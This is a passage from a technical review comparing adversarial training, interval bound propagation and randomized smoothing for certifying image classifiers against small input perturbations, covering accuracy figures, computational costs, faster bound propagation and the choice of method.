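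Comparing smoothing with interval training on ImageNet requires a smaller box. The best interval-based result, from Exp-IBP in 2023, is 13.3% certified accuracy at 1/255 and 22.7% clean accuracy, on 64 × 64-pixel images. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the smoothing method Multiscale had 75.0% clean accuracy and certified 25.2% of full-size images at an ℓ2 radius of 2.0, which is large enough to contain the 1/255 box.

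The difference in resolution doesn't make this comparison unfair to interval training. Averaging blocks of pixels never increases the largest change to any value, so if every value in the full-size image changes by at most 1/255, so does every value in the averaged image. A certificate for the averaged image therefore also covers the full-size one.

Smoothing is thus well ahead on ImageNet, even though the √d factor is largest there. It can start with a classifier that already recognises the 1,000 classes, while interval-trained networks misclassify most of the clean images. Here, that loss of accuracy matters more than the reduction in smoothing's radius from the conversion.

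### What each route costs

The first two rows of the next table follow from how the methods work and haven't changed since 2019. Each entry in the other rows includes the year of its result.

| | Adversarial training | Interval training | Randomized smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | None | Certain, for the network itself | At least 99.9% probability per certificate, for the vote |
| Natural norm | Whichever norm the training attack uses | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
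| Training cost | K + 1 times ordinary training with K attack steps (2017); about the same as ordinary training with the free method (2019) | About twice ordinary training with IBP (2020) | About the same as ordinary training with added noise (2018); no new training with a diffusion denoiser (2023) |
| Cost per prediction | One pass (2017) | One pass (2018) | 100 passes, or 0.15 seconds on ImageNet (2019) |
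| Cost per certificate | No proof for any of ten images within 1,000 seconds each (2026) | About two passes with interval bounds (2018); up to 1,000 seconds with a complete verifier (2026) | 100,000 passes, or 110 seconds on ImageNet (2019); 10,000 passes, or 14 seconds on CIFAR-10 with a denoiser (2025) |
| Largest dataset and network | Full-size ImageNet, Swin-L transformer (2024) | ImageNet at 64 × 64, WideResNet (2020) | Full-size ImageNet, transformer with 305 million parameters and a denoiser with 552 million (2025) |
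| Clean accuracy kept on ImageNet | 78.8% at 4/255 (2024) | 22.7% at 1/255 (2023) | 74.4% with σ = 0.5 (2025) |

Adversarial and interval training require extra computation before deployment, but the trained network then runs like any other. Smoothing does most of its extra computation after deployment and repeats it for every input. At Cohen and colleagues' speeds, one graphics processor would need 42 hours to predict labels for a million ImageNet images, using 100 noisy copies of each. Certifying the predictions would take about three and a half years. Running the copies in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

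Smoothing methods with several noise levels can have less predictable running times. In Sun and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, Multiscale took 20 seconds per image on average, but 42 seconds when it had to try all three levels. Their own dual method took the same time for every image.

The computation needed for an interval certificate varies even more, because networks trained on mixed losses at small radii often need branch and bound for certification. A system that must certify every input as it arrives may therefore need a network with lower accuracy but tighter intervals.

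### Faster bound propagation

Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, made bounds faster to compute without changing them. Linear-relaxation methods store large tables of coefficients relating neurons in one layer to those in another. Most entries are zero, and the positions of the rest usually depend only on the network's architecture. Existing software recomputes these positions in every analysis, often leaving the graphics processor idle while it does so.

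Their system, Scepter, works out the patterns once for each architecture and generates a program of mostly numerical steps that can be reused with different weights and inputs. Singh and colleagues prove that this program gives the same bounds as the general method in exact arithmetic.

They tested eight kinds of analysis on 44 networks. One was DeepPoly, a linear relaxation closely related to CROWN. Scepter completed it on a ResNet50 with 2.9 million neurons and a VGG-16 with 13.6 million. No competing DeepPoly implementation completed a network with more than about 968,000 neurons. The next table compares Scepter's speed with that of auto_LiRPA, Xu and colleagues' software. The overall figures are geometric means over the networks that both systems completed.

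| Analysis | Overall speed-up | ResNet50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 14.8× | 3.0× | 1.2× |
| CROWN-IBP | 11.1× | 2.8× | 1.3× |
| DeepPoly | 5.7× | only Scepter finished | only Scepter finished |

For IBP and CROWN-IBP, the gain nearly disappears on the largest network, probably because big networks already keep the processor busy with arithmetic, so there is less idle time to remove.

This changes the outlook for verification more than for interval training. IBP was already fast enough for downscaled ImageNet in 2019, and its main problem there was low clean accuracy. Even when an analysis finishes, its bounds may be too loose to be useful. CROWN's bounds were too loose to certify most digits for Jovanović and colleagues' PGD-trained network, and computing them faster would not have tightened them.

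Speed helps when the verifier can split a problem into smaller ones. Singh and colleagues checked 80 stability properties of a neural network that controls a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. They split each input region into many small boxes and used DeepPoly to bound the network's outputs on each box. Scepter proved all 80 properties within 19 seconds each. With auto_LiRPA and the same splitting procedure, only 12 finished within 25 seconds. On a second set of 36 control problems, Scepter solved 33 and auto_LiRPA solved 32, so the benefit depends on how many problems would otherwise run out of time.

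### Large pretrained models

Smoothing is the easiest route to apply to a model someone else has trained, because adding a denoiser in front of the model can adapt it to smoothing. For CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues put a 50-million-parameter diffusion model in front of an 87-million-parameter vision transformer. For ImageNet, they used the much larger pair in the cost table.

Pre-training helps mainly at small radii. In Salman and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, it raised certified accuracy from 73% to 80% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25, but left it at 38% at a radius of 1.0. This may be because heavy noise destroys the details that a better classifier could use.

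Sun and colleagues also used smoothing to choose between existing models. The noise estimator from their dual method acts as a router, sending each image to a classifier that specialises in one noise level. Better specialists improved the whole system's results. They propose extending this to networks with deterministic certificates, such as those from interval training. For ℓ∞ threats, though, the smoothed router's radius would still be its ℓ2 radius divided by √d, so the router could become the weakest part of the system.

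Adversarial training also works with large transformers, as the Swin-L and ViT-L results show, but it has to change the weights. Interval training is the hardest to apply here, because intervals stay tight only if few weights cancel each other out. A pretrained model would probably have to lose much of what it had learned before IBP could certify it.

None of these image results carries over directly to language models. An attacker can change a pixel's value slightly, but text is made of separate words or word fragments. A certificate for text therefore needs its own definition of a small change, such as replacing a few words with synonyms.

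### Choosing a route

Adversarial training is the practical choice for a large image classifier that has to answer quickly, if its users don't need a proof of robustness. It keeps most of the clean accuracy and adds no computation at prediction time. Users should test the trained network with AutoAttack and with attacks designed for that network, and should expect the measured robust accuracy to fall as attacks improve.

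Small networks in control systems are a better match for bound propagation. Their inputs are often sensor readings, each with a known range of error, and these ranges form a box. The networks have few enough inputs and neurons for splitting to work, as the quadrotor example shows. A deterministic proof also covers the network that runs in the system. For image classifiers, interval training makes the most sense at larger ℓ∞ radii on simple data such as digits, where it certifies much more than smoothing can.

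Smoothing is almost the only option for someone who needs a guarantee for an existing large classifier. It works best when the attacker's total ℓ2 change is small and each decision is important enough to justify thousands of passes, so it suits a medical image that a hospital analyses once better than a video stream. If the delay is unacceptable, networks that limit how sharply their outputs can change with the input can also provide certificates. Cullen and colleagues note that these can be ten times faster than smoothing, but they support fewer architectures and often certify smaller radii.
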